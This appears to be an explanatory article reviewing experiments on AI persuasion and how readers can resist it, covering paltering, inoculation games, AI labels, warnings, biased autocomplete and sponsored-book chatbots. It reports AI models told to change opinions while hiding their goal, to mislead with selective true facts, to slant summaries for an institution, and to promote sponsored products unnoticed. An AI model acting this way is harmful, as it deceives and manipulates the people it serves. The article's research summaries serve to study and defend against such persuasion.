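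More false claims didn't go with more persuasion. The fact-checker rated 88.6% of Gemini's claims for the theories as false and 40.7% of Claude's, yet Claude persuaded people more. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that falsehoods weren't what made AI persuasive.

Participants in this experiment also drafted social media posts about their theory and said how likely they would be to share them. The three models that promoted the theories made people only slightly more willing to post in favour of them, and none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. Arguing against the theories cut that willingness by 23.9 percentage points. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of false beliefs they got from a chatbot.

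### Misleading with accurate facts

The third experiment matters most to readers who rely on fact-checking. In it, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares this experiment with the first two.

| Experiment | Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for / against | False claims when arguing for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
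| First | GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 / −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Second | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 / −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Third | Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 / −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

The instruction cut the misleading chatbot's effect by about two-thirds and left the honest chatbot about as persuasive as before. But belief in theories that were overwhelmingly false still rose by 4.6 points after conversations in which nearly all the claims passed the fact-check.

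The 4.6-point average also understates how well accurate facts can support a false conclusion. In about 15% of these conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory. Often it set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as in the second experiment.

This is selective evidence, which some researchers call paltering. A chatbot can emphasise suggestive facts, drop the context that explains them, or put two true statements side by side so that they imply a false one. A few of the chatbot's claims were false, so the experiment isn't a pure test of selective evidence. But a reader who checked each claim would have found little to object to.

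Selective evidence did harm well before chatbots became common. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that factual but misleading posts reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times more than false posts that fact-checkers had flagged. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) gives the example of an accurate article about a young, healthy person who died after receiving the vaccine. Such deaths were rare, but a reader who sees only that story may not consider how many people were vaccinated without harm.

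The figure of 46 reflects reach more than persuasive power. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the misleading posts were less persuasive than the flagged falsehoods, but far more people saw them. An accurate but misleading story is dangerous partly because nobody has an obvious reason to flag it.

Selective evidence may be uncommon when a question has one provably right answer. Jones and colleagues found that persuaders misled people with true statements alone in only 1.4% of conversations. Their raters also agreed least about which statements were misleading, which suggests that this kind of deception is hard to identify even for people looking for it. Policy arguments leave much more room for selective evidence because they involve many relevant facts and have no single correct answer to contradict.

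### Both sides, unevenly

Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, give a reason to doubt that readers can catch selective evidence just by checking whether a text mentions the other side. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve versions of language models summarised the six facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution that wanted a particular outcome, such as more customers.

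Even when working for the institution, the models included about 99% of the favourable facts and 99% of the unfavourable ones, but they presented them differently. In pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the share with the favourable fact first rose by about 11 percentage points on average. All 12 versions also slanted their wording towards the institution's goal. For example, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it sound small.

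Most of these summaries would pass a check for missing facts. But the test probably makes models look more thorough than they would be elsewhere, because the researchers gave them a short list of facts to summarise. Anyone who wants a one-sided text can give the model only the favourable facts, and the model may be unable to detect what is missing.

### Why conceding a point can help

Writers have a practical reason to bring up the other side and answer it. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) summarises an analysis of two-sided messages, which are messages that mention opposing arguments. Across 42 studies, two-sided messages that rebutted objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages (a correlation of 0.08, or about 0.16 standard deviations). Across another 65 studies, two-sided messages that raised objections without answering them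 were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones (a correlation of −0.05).

Both effects are small and unreliable. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, combined 107 studies of both kinds, with 20,111 people, and found no average difference between two-sided and one-sided messages. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a clear gain or a clear loss.

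The gain in credibility from raising an objection also seems to depend on answering it. In *The credibility of refutation in two-sided anti-drug messages*, 853 adolescents found messages about binge drinking and marijuana more credible when the messages rebutted the other side than when they only mentioned it. A writer who answers an objection appears to have thought about the matter, and readers aren't left wondering whether anyone has an answer.

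Two-sided messages seem to keep their advantage when an AI is named as the source. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, showed 543 Chinese adults a false claim that pregnant women shouldn't have the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. Some corrections gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe. Others first acknowledged common worries and then answered them. On a scale from 1 to 7, belief that the vaccine is safe averaged 5.34 after the one-sided corrections and 5.65 after the two-sided ones. The gap didn't clearly differ whether the correction was attributed to a chatbot, the national health authority or no particular source.

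The corrections in that study were true, so it was good that people believed them. But a dishonest writer can use the same structure and choose to answer a weak objection, or a distorted version of a strong one.

Distortion can make readers trust a writer less when they notice it. In three experiments reported in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026), a total of 600 people read short debates about which charity to support. When the second speaker misrepresented the first, readers trusted the second speaker less, by nearly 0.4 points on a 7-point scale, and found the reply less reasonable. They trusted the second speaker no more for summarizing the first speaker's view fairly than for ignoring it. However, the misrepresentation had no detectable effect on how persuasive the reply was.

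Those readers had just seen the first speaker's words, so they could compare the two. Someone reading a single article usually sees the other side only as the writer describes it. A concession is therefore weak evidence of fairness, and even the covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' study often began with a concession.

### What the library passage leaves out

Most readers who applied this check would pass the library passage. Its proposal is modest, and the writer begins by conceding that libraries "have served this town well". This concession doesn't weaken the writer's case, because it isn't an objection to closing branches and needs no answer. The sentence about money for other services mildly suggests an either-or choice.

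The passage gives visitor numbers only for 2019 and 2025. In this fictional town, visits dropped to a low of 80,000 in 2021 and have since risen by 72.5%. Between 2019 and 2025, the council cut the libraries' opening hours from 5,000 to 3,000 a year.

| | 2019 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 200,000 | 138,000 | −31% |
| Opening hours | 5,000 | 3,000 | −40% |
| Visits per opening hour | 40 | 46 | +15% |

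Opening hours fell by more than visits did, so the libraries are busier when they are open than they were in 2019. The phrase "the way residents use them has changed" could lead readers to think that people have lost interest. Given the missing figures, people may instead be visiting less because the libraries are open for fewer hours.

The omitted figures don't prove that closing branches is wrong. Perhaps the same people are visiting during fewer hours, or the town needs the money more elsewhere. A campaigner for the libraries could also mislead people by announcing that visits have soared by 72.5%, without mentioning that the increase is measured from the worst year.

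Adding a concession would make the original passage look fairer without fixing it:

> **Invented text**
>
> Some residents correctly point out that visits have risen since 2021. But they are still 31% below their 2019 level, and a partial recovery is not a reason to keep every branch open.

This version includes an inconvenient fact and a response to it, an approach that tends to work slightly better in experiments. It still leaves out the opening hours, which are the bigger problem for the writer's case.

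Asking "What else would I need to know before agreeing?" is more useful than asking "Is this extreme?" or "Does it mention the other side?" For the library passage, a reader might ask what happened between 2019 and 2025, and whether anything besides demand could have reduced visits. This takes more effort than looking for capital letters, and it can turn into general suspicion, because every text leaves something out. A gap matters only if the missing fact could change the conclusion. None of the experiments above tested whether teaching people to ask this question improves their discernment.

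Asking the question also doesn't answer it. A regular visitor might remember that the branch used to open on Saturdays, but a stranger to the town would have to look up the opening hours somewhere else.

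## Naming the manipulation technique

The library passage uses evidence selectively, an old trick often called cherry-picking. Some games, videos and lessons teach people to recognise tricks like this in text on any topic. Most of them use inoculation, which means showing people weakened examples of a manipulation technique so that they recognise it later.

People with this training get better at spotting the techniques it covers, at least in examples written by researchers. Researchers disagree about how much it improves discernment. No one seems to have published a trial in which people learned to spot these techniques and were then tested on calm, persuasive text written by AI.

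### How inoculation works

The psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea in 1961, by analogy with vaccination: people who have practised on a feeble version of a bad argument should cope better with a strong one. The APA statement distinguishes lessons about one false claim from lessons about techniques that turn up in many. A lesson on a technique might go like this (the example is invented):

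1. **Warning.** Some people will try to win you over by pretending that you have only two options.
2. **Weakened example.** "Either we ban homework or our children will never be happy."
3. **Explanation.** This is a false choice. A school could also set less homework, or make it optional.

The warning puts people on guard, the example is too silly to convince anyone, and the explanation gives them a rebuttal they can reuse. This lesson is passive because it supplies the rebuttal, whereas an active lesson makes people work it out for themselves.

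### Games and videos

The best-known active lesson is Bad News, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players build a following by spreading misinformation and score points by using six techniques: discrediting opponents, emotional language, stirring up hostility between groups, impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling.

In the first evaluation of the game Bad News, about 14,000 players rated headlines before and after playing, and they rated the fake ones as less reliable afterwards. The study had no control group. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) added one. Its 196 participants judged 18 fake headlines before and after playing either Bad News or an unrelated game. The Bad News players improved more at spotting misinformation techniques and also became more confident in their judgments.

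Videos are easier to distribute than a game. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested five, each about 90 seconds long, on these techniques:

- emotionally manipulative language
- incoherence, or arguments that contradict each other
- false choices
- scapegoating, or blaming one person or group for a problem with many causes
- attacks on a person instead of the person's argument

Viewers got better at distinguishing posts that used the technique from neutral ones. The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) reports that the ads reached about 5.4 million users and cost around five cents a view.

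In all these tests, people were asked to judge posts, which researchers had often written to contain the technique. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested the emotional language video without asking people to judge the posts. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through part of a simulated feed, watched either that video or a control video, and then continued scrolling.

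When the feed contained real tweets, the video made no clear difference to how often people liked or shared emotional ones. That may not mean the video failed, since an emotional tweet isn't necessarily manipulative. But the video also didn't reduce sharing when researchers had written the posts to illustrate all five techniques. It reduced the sharing of manipulative posts only when every post came from the set written to test emotional language, and then by a modest 0.16 standard deviations. People had apparently learned the technique but didn't think to look for it when the feed also contained other kinds of posts.

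### The dispute over discernment

Lower trust in fake headlines could mean that players had become more suspicious of everything. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated Basol and colleagues' test four times with more true tweets. The game lowered belief in false tweets every time, but it also lowered belief in true ones by the same or nearly the same amount.

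Even comparing average ratings for true and false news can be misleading. Suppose a player rates every true headline 6 out of 7 and every false one 4 before the game, then rates the true ones 5 and the false ones 2 afterward. The gap has grown from 2 points to 3, but the player has only become stricter, because they already rated every true headline above every false one before the game.

Critics of the game therefore prefer a measure from signal detection theory called the area under the curve. It is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, list earlier trials that researchers have reanalysed in this way. Four of them show the pattern and its main exception, with changes in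 standard deviations:

| Trial of Bad News | Gain in discernment | Shift towards suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluation | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Basol and colleagues, people who played the game | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.47 |
| A 2022 test with real-world misinformation, first experiment | 0.02 (could be chance) | 0.37 |
| A 2023 test with Indian headlines | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The gain in the first evaluation is doubtful, because players already rated the true headlines near the top of the scale before the game. The Indian result looks much stronger, but all 1,002 participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier.

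Seabrooke and colleagues checked this with 150 Indians, giving half of them the two sets in the opposite order. The average score was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion did not clearly rise either. But the test was coarse. Each set had two true headlines and six false ones, which make only 12 true-false pairs, so changing the order of one pair moves a person's score by 0.08.

The game's defenders read the evidence differently. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, the source of the table's third row, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) concluded that discernment had improved, mainly because players trusted misinformation less. They acknowledged that trust in real news fell slightly in one experiment. In another, it fell for one set of headlines and rose for the other, so they suspected that the choice of headlines was partly responsible.

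The defenders' strongest reply uses the same kind of analysis as the critics. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford's commentary, *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the critics' original reanalysis, which covered only eight studies. The meta-analysis first appeared online two months before Seabrooke and colleagues published their new test, but they don't discuss it.

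Simchon and colleagues have much more data, so inoculation probably improves discernment on average. That doesn't settle whether Bad News does, or whether the improvement is big enough to matter. Seabrooke and colleagues dismiss some statistically clear gains as negligible, including one of 0.06 standard deviations among Swedish school students. Both camps also have a stake in the answer. Sander van der Linden, one of the meta-analysts, ran the first evaluation of Bad News with Roozenbeek, and the critics have been developing a rival training method based on practice with examples.

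Results also depend on the technique taught. Biddlestone tested videos on polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts with 1,583 people. All three helped viewers detect manipulative content, but only the polarisation video made them better at telling it from non-manipulative content.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that Bad News gives people too little practice in recognising true news. They also doubt that the techniques it teaches are unique to fake news, since reputable newspapers' coverage of COVID-19 was also highly polarised.

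Practice with true news seems to help. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) found in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* that feedback exercises after a game improved people's discernment, mostly by making them better at recognising real news. But in one experiment that compared the game Bad News with and without the exercises, discernment rose by only 0.06 standard deviations with them and didn't rise without them.

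The protection can also wear off. Researchers at the University of Geneva gave people one of several protective messages and then 20 pieces of climate disinformation. The benefit was small and disappeared after the second piece.

### Seven techniques in true and false claims

Training people to distrust a technique makes most sense if the technique helps falsehoods more than truths. The European Commission's research service tested this with 5,121 people in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen published the results in November 2026 in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, although the fieldwork dates from spring 2024.

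Each person read eight statements about climate change, four true and four false. Five of the eight used a persuasion technique and three were plain. People then rated how much they agreed with the underlying claim on a scale from 1 to 6. The table shows the change in agreement compared with plain statements. Changes smaller than 0.08 points could be due to chance.

| Technique | Wording used | True claims | False claims |
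|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | "These experts in the field of climate science confirm that…" | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Either-or argument | "There is no middle ground." | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Appeal to popularity | "The overwhelming majority of people and scientists agrees that…" | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| Casting doubt | "Shouldn't we take into account that…?" | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Loaded language | "Do not be misguided…" | −0.11 | −0.11 |
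| Conversation stopper | "This is all you need to know!" | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Name-calling | "Only wannabe-experts disregard that…" | −0.35 | −0.17 |

On average, the techniques backfired, lowering agreement with true claims by 0.15 points with no clear effect on false ones. The gap in agreement between true and false claims therefore shrank from 1.26 points to 1.15. Name-calling lowered agreement with true claims twice as much as with false ones. Loaded language lowered agreement with both equally, whereas emotional wording in Phillips and colleagues' headlines hurt false claims more than true ones.

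Only appeals to authority and either-or arguments made people agree more with false claims. These increases were small compared with people's overall 1.2-point preference for true claims. Still, a manipulator would want to keep these two techniques, and neither requires angry language.

The statements with techniques were also longer than the plain ones (an average of 65 words against 42) and harder to understand. Adjusting for how hard people found them didn't change the pattern, but length may still have affected the results. Agreement with true claims started higher and so had more room to drop, although only about 29% of people who read a plain true statement agreed with it completely.

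Bruns and colleagues recommend that training focus on appeals to authority, either-or arguments and name-calling. They also warn that this training could make people distrust reliable sources. That could happen because they chose techniques that software had detected in mainstream news as well as in outlets known for misinformation.

### Techniques that survive a calm tone

The wording in the experiment was blunt. The Joint Research Centre's *Some persuasion techniques make misinformation more persuasive but backfire for true information*, a summary for policymakers, says it is unclear whether the findings apply to subtler wording. A language model can easily produce subtler wording, and even persuasion-detection software missed more persuasion after Modzelewski and colleagues used models to make it subtle.

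Some techniques are nearly impossible to use calmly. Trolling and name-calling lose most of their force without insults, and emotional language has to become so mild that few readers would object to it. Others need no heat at all. These invented examples concern the fictional town's libraries:

| Technique | Obvious version | Calm version |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | "Every expert on Earth agrees!" | "Specialists in public services regard fewer, larger branches as good practice." |
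| Either-or argument | "Close branches or go bankrupt!" | "The council must choose between its branches and home care." |
| Scapegoating | "Greedy librarians have bled us dry!" | "Staffing remains the main source of pressure on the budget." |
| Attack on a person | "The campaigners are selfish dinosaurs!" | "Some long-standing campaigners may find change difficult." |
| Cherry-picking | "Visits have collapsed by 31%!" | "Recorded visits fell by 31%." |

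Readers can recognise the obvious versions from the wording alone. Most of the calm ones could also come from an honest writer, so readers need outside facts to tell the difference. "The council must choose" is a false choice only if the council has another option. The claim that staffing is the main pressure on the budget may be true. Relying on experts is often sensible, but it becomes a trick when the experts don't exist, don't agree or know nothing about the subject.

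A careful reader can catch incoherence without looking anything up, by noticing two sentences that contradict each other. Naming the other calm techniques mainly helps the reader know what to ask, such as "Which specialists?" or "What other options?"

### Tests against machine-written persuasion

Komissarov proposes using inoculation to prepare people for misleading AI, but describes the idea as untested. Two experiments come close to a test.

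*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Participants read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article, and the researchers lightly edited it. Some participants first read a passage explaining that AI can be biased and invent things. The researchers call this a "source-focused" inoculation, because it discredits the writer rather than teaching people to recognise techniques in general.

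The passage lowered people's trust in AI, but in the first experiment it made no detectable difference to how far they accepted the article's view of economics. Neither did ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes.

The second experiment is closer to the question. It used a new article that backed its case with invented professors, conferences and statistics in a businesslike tone. The warning was longer, and this time it mentioned fake experts and fake evidence. With the warning, reliance on the article fell by 0.25 standard deviations, which could still be chance. A 77-word correction after the article lowered reliance by 0.36, a clear effect but not clearly bigger than the warning's. People who got both ended up about where they would have been without the article.

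Spearing and colleagues think the warning alone may have failed because readers didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. Someone can know that AI invents evidence and still be unable to tell whether a particular professor exists.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. About half of the 274 American participants played through the stages of a language model's training, composing persuasive messages and seeing how models use emotional appeals and personal details. The rest watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then interacted with an AI agent whose goal was to get a charity donation, money for no stated reason, or a booking at a particular hotel.

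The lesson cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the untrained people had been persuaded, about 37% of the trained people would have been. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from almost no effect to a cut of about two-thirds.

Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the request for a real charity, so the training seems to have made people more suspicious in general. It may also have helped them distinguish between the requests. Among people who paid, the trained group gave more to the charity than the untrained group (an average of $72 against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61). But those averages cover only people whom the AI had persuaded, and the experiment didn't compare calm persuasion with any other kind.

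*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) is about a short warning that chatbots may try to persuade people. The warning leaves out the examples and explanations that make up the rest of an inoculation.

### Cherry-picking in the library passage

None of the six techniques in Bad News appears in the library passage. The five videos would not help much more, because the passage only hints at an either-or choice, and the council really cannot spend the same money twice.

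Other games do teach players to spot cherry-picked data, the one real trick in the library passage. *The games 'inoculating' us against health misinformation* (Joi, 2026) describes two of them, Cranky Uncle Vaccine and BadVaxx. A weakened example of the trick might be an ice cream seller who boasts in July that sales have tripled since January. The figures are right, but almost any ice cream seller could say the same because sales rise in summer.

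A reader who remembered the ice cream seller might ask what happened between 2019 and 2025 and discover the recovery since 2021. Asking that would be less likely to reveal the cut in opening hours.

The name "cherry-picking" can also mislead. Honest writers often summarise a period by comparing its first and last years, so a reader who called every such comparison cherry-picking would accuse many of them unfairly. Here the accusation is fair only because of the missing opening hours.

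## Asking what the writer wants

Readers can ask who wants them to believe a text, and why. A reader who learned that the council wrote the library passage, for example, might ask what the council has done to its own libraries since 2019. That question leads to the opening hours much more directly than naming a trick would.

Having a language model remove the anger and typos from a text doesn't change what its author wants. In experiments, people who learned that a chatbot was trying to persuade them typically changed their views about half as much. Learning only that it was an AI usually made little difference. But warnings failed in some settings, and where they worked, they also weakened persuasion based on accurate facts.

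### Why the aim matters

Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and how. The consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright built a theory around it in 1994, arguing that recognising a persuasion attempt changes what the message means to the person receiving it. Suppose a shop assistant tells you that a coat suits you, and you then learn that she earns a commission on it. You now hear the same compliment as a sales technique, and you may look for objections or ask what she would have said about a cheaper coat.

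The theory also predicts when telling people about an author will have no effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, draw on earlier research into sponsored posts to argue that a disclosure changes people's responses only when it reveals an intention they hadn't noticed. By this argument, telling people that a car advertisement is trying to sell cars would not change their responses, because they already know.

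A hidden purpose is part of what makes persuasion manipulative, so a reader who asks what the writer wants is at least looking for the right thing.

### An AI label and a statement of aims

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots had been especially persuasive, and gave the model the same instruction to argue with facts and evidence without revealing its goal.

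About a third of the participants saw no disclosure. Another third first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a note that they would be talking to a chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. For the rest, the card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its actual instructions and the methods it would use, and said that it had been told to hide its goal. Their banner included the words "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The chatbot had no information about which version a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt.

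| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0 to 100 scale) | People who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% |

The label on its own made practically no difference, even though 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. People already knew they were talking to an AI. Even in the group with no label, 98% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

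Revealing the aim halved the shift. People who knew the aim were more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, looked harder for flaws in the arguments and found the conversation more manipulative. They stayed engaged, sending slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure, and didn't become noticeably angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and were more willing to see it penalised.

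Persuasion knowledge theory predicts this result. The result doesn't prove that arguing back protected people, because they answered the questions about it after giving their final opinions. People who have just read that a chatbot is trying to change their minds may also be reluctant to admit that it succeeded. And the fuller card contained several pieces of information, so learning that the chatbot had been told to keep its goal secret might have put people off even without the rest.

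The result is awkward for lawmakers. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that companies also disclose the chatbot's purpose, much as a separate EU regulation requires political advertisers to name their sponsors.

### Labels on articles and disguised chatbots

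One might expect an AI label to have more effect on an article, because readers often don't know who or what wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

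Among people who saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had and the others weren't sure. Most readers therefore learned something new from the AI label, and nearly everyone who saw it believed it. But labelling barely changed how persuasive the messages were. They moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the difference between labelled and unlabelled ones was about a tenth of a point. Messages labelled as human did about 1 point better than those labelled as AI, a gap that could easily be chance. The labels also didn't affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

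The label described the author as an expert, which may have offset any distrust of machines, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages. A blunter label on a text with more errors might have a larger effect. But the simplest reading is that you can know a machine wrote something without knowing what anyone wants from you.

Disguising a chatbot as a person gives less consistent results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people each talked with GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief they held. Some participants read that their partner was an AI, others that it was an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, whichever description they had read. In the "expert" group, 45% wrote comments showing that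 they thought their partner was human, and 21% suspected an AI.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories and got a different result. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI and by 13 among people who thought their partner was human. The researchers excluded 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human. If these people were also harder to persuade, excluding them would exaggerate the gap, although their initial beliefs were similar to the other participants'.

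Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI to do better because they thought people would see a machine as impartial. But participants thought the supposed human was more neutral, and this was associated with a larger change of mind. So a label may matter when it changes what people assume about the other side's motives. In that experiment, the AI label weakened a correction meant to bring people closer to the facts.

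### A warning that names no one

Few manipulators will publish the instructions they give an AI, so a warning that works without them would be much more useful. Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested one in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, published in September 2026. The warning takes a few seconds to read and explains that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may have motives besides informing people, and may present information selectively. Its key sentence is "They can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate."

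In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed either housing with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model usually argued against the person's existing view. Warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%).

Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this had no detectable benefit. The general warning alone reduced the change by 46%, roughly as much as the full disclosure did in the British experiment. Reminding people that someone might be trying to persuade them can be enough, and they don't seem to need the details.

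The percentages sound more impressive than the raw numbers, since the warnings reduced the average change by about 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. But the housing experiment counted which of two charities people chose to receive $100, so its result doesn't depend entirely on what they were willing to admit about their opinions.

General trust in AI fell by less than a point out of 100, which could be chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. The sign is weak, because someone can trust AI as much as ever and still dismiss good evidence from a chatbot they have just read a warning about. To measure discernment, the researchers would have needed to test the same warning on a chatbot giving balanced advice.

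Some evidence from outside politics supports warnings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that people doing medical tasks followed an AI's wrong suggestions less often when the researchers stressed how often it erred rather than how often it was right. But that warning was about mistakes, which an AI can make without trying to get anything from the reader.

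### Playing the part of a model

People can also grow warier through experience, as those in Liu and colleagues' quiz did after catching Claude arguing for wrong answers. Fan and colleagues tried to supply some of that experience in advance. Their role-playing lesson, which cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%, takes about 15 minutes and puts the player through three stages of a language model's training:

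1. **Predicting text.** The player picks the most likely next word. Some examples show how a model can absorb stereotypes, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman.
2. **Copying good answers.** The player answers questions by imitating examples, including persuasive messages about losing weight.
3. **Pleasing a judge.** The player sees two acceptable answers and has to choose the one that earns the higher reward.

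Wrong choices make the player's score worse, as they would for a real model in training. The last stage is the most relevant to this check because it shows that a model's answers depend on what somebody chose to reward.

It is unclear why the lesson worked. Players rated their own knowledge of AI more highly afterwards than people who had watched a video on its history did, but these ratings didn't predict who resisted persuasion. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so distrust doesn't explain it either. One hint comes from the reasons people gave for refusing to pay the agent that asked for money without saying why. Players mentioned the AI itself more often than other people did, for instance complaining that it was vague or kept repeating itself.

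Players sometimes resisted the AI's recommendation without disliking the AI. They were somewhat less likely to book the hotel it was promoting, yet they rated the AI as more truthful than the other group did.

Fan and colleagues used no real money and tested people in the same session as the training. A short warning takes far less time than the fifteen-minute training and seems to work at least for the conversation that follows it. The training would be more useful if it still protected people weeks later, when they saw no warning, but nobody has checked whether it does.

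### When the words feel like your own

The strongest evidence against relying on warnings comes from experiments with writing assistants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. People wrote a short essay on a disputed subject while an AI that the researchers had set to favour one side offered to complete their sentences.

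In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who saw suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point more favourable on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. Views shifted even among the 30% or so who never accepted a suggestion. The suggestions also changed people's views more than a plain list of the same arguments did. Most users thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

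For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people on subjects such as the death penalty, weeks before the participants wrote anything. They explicitly warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others after they had finished. Neither approach reduced the shift.

The same kind of warning works before a conversation but fails before an essay, and the reason isn't obvious. Williams-Ceci wonders whether the warning has to appear next to each suggestion, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Orchinik and Rand's participants read theirs only once, before the chat began. A more likely explanation is that people in a chat can doubt the other side's claims and answer back, whereas people writing with an assistant are composing their own argument, so it would be odd for them to ask what the writer wants. Earlier psychological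 research found that writing in favour of a view can make people adopt it, perhaps because they infer their opinions from what they have written or because the arguments come to mind more easily afterwards.

These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they don't show how long the change lasts.

### When people don't mind

Warnings also did little to help shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to receive from a real catalogue. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with one of five recent models.

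The last column of the table gives the average detection score. A person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
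| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

With the warning and labels, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people who saw the word "Sponsored" still didn't report that the chatbot had favoured those books.

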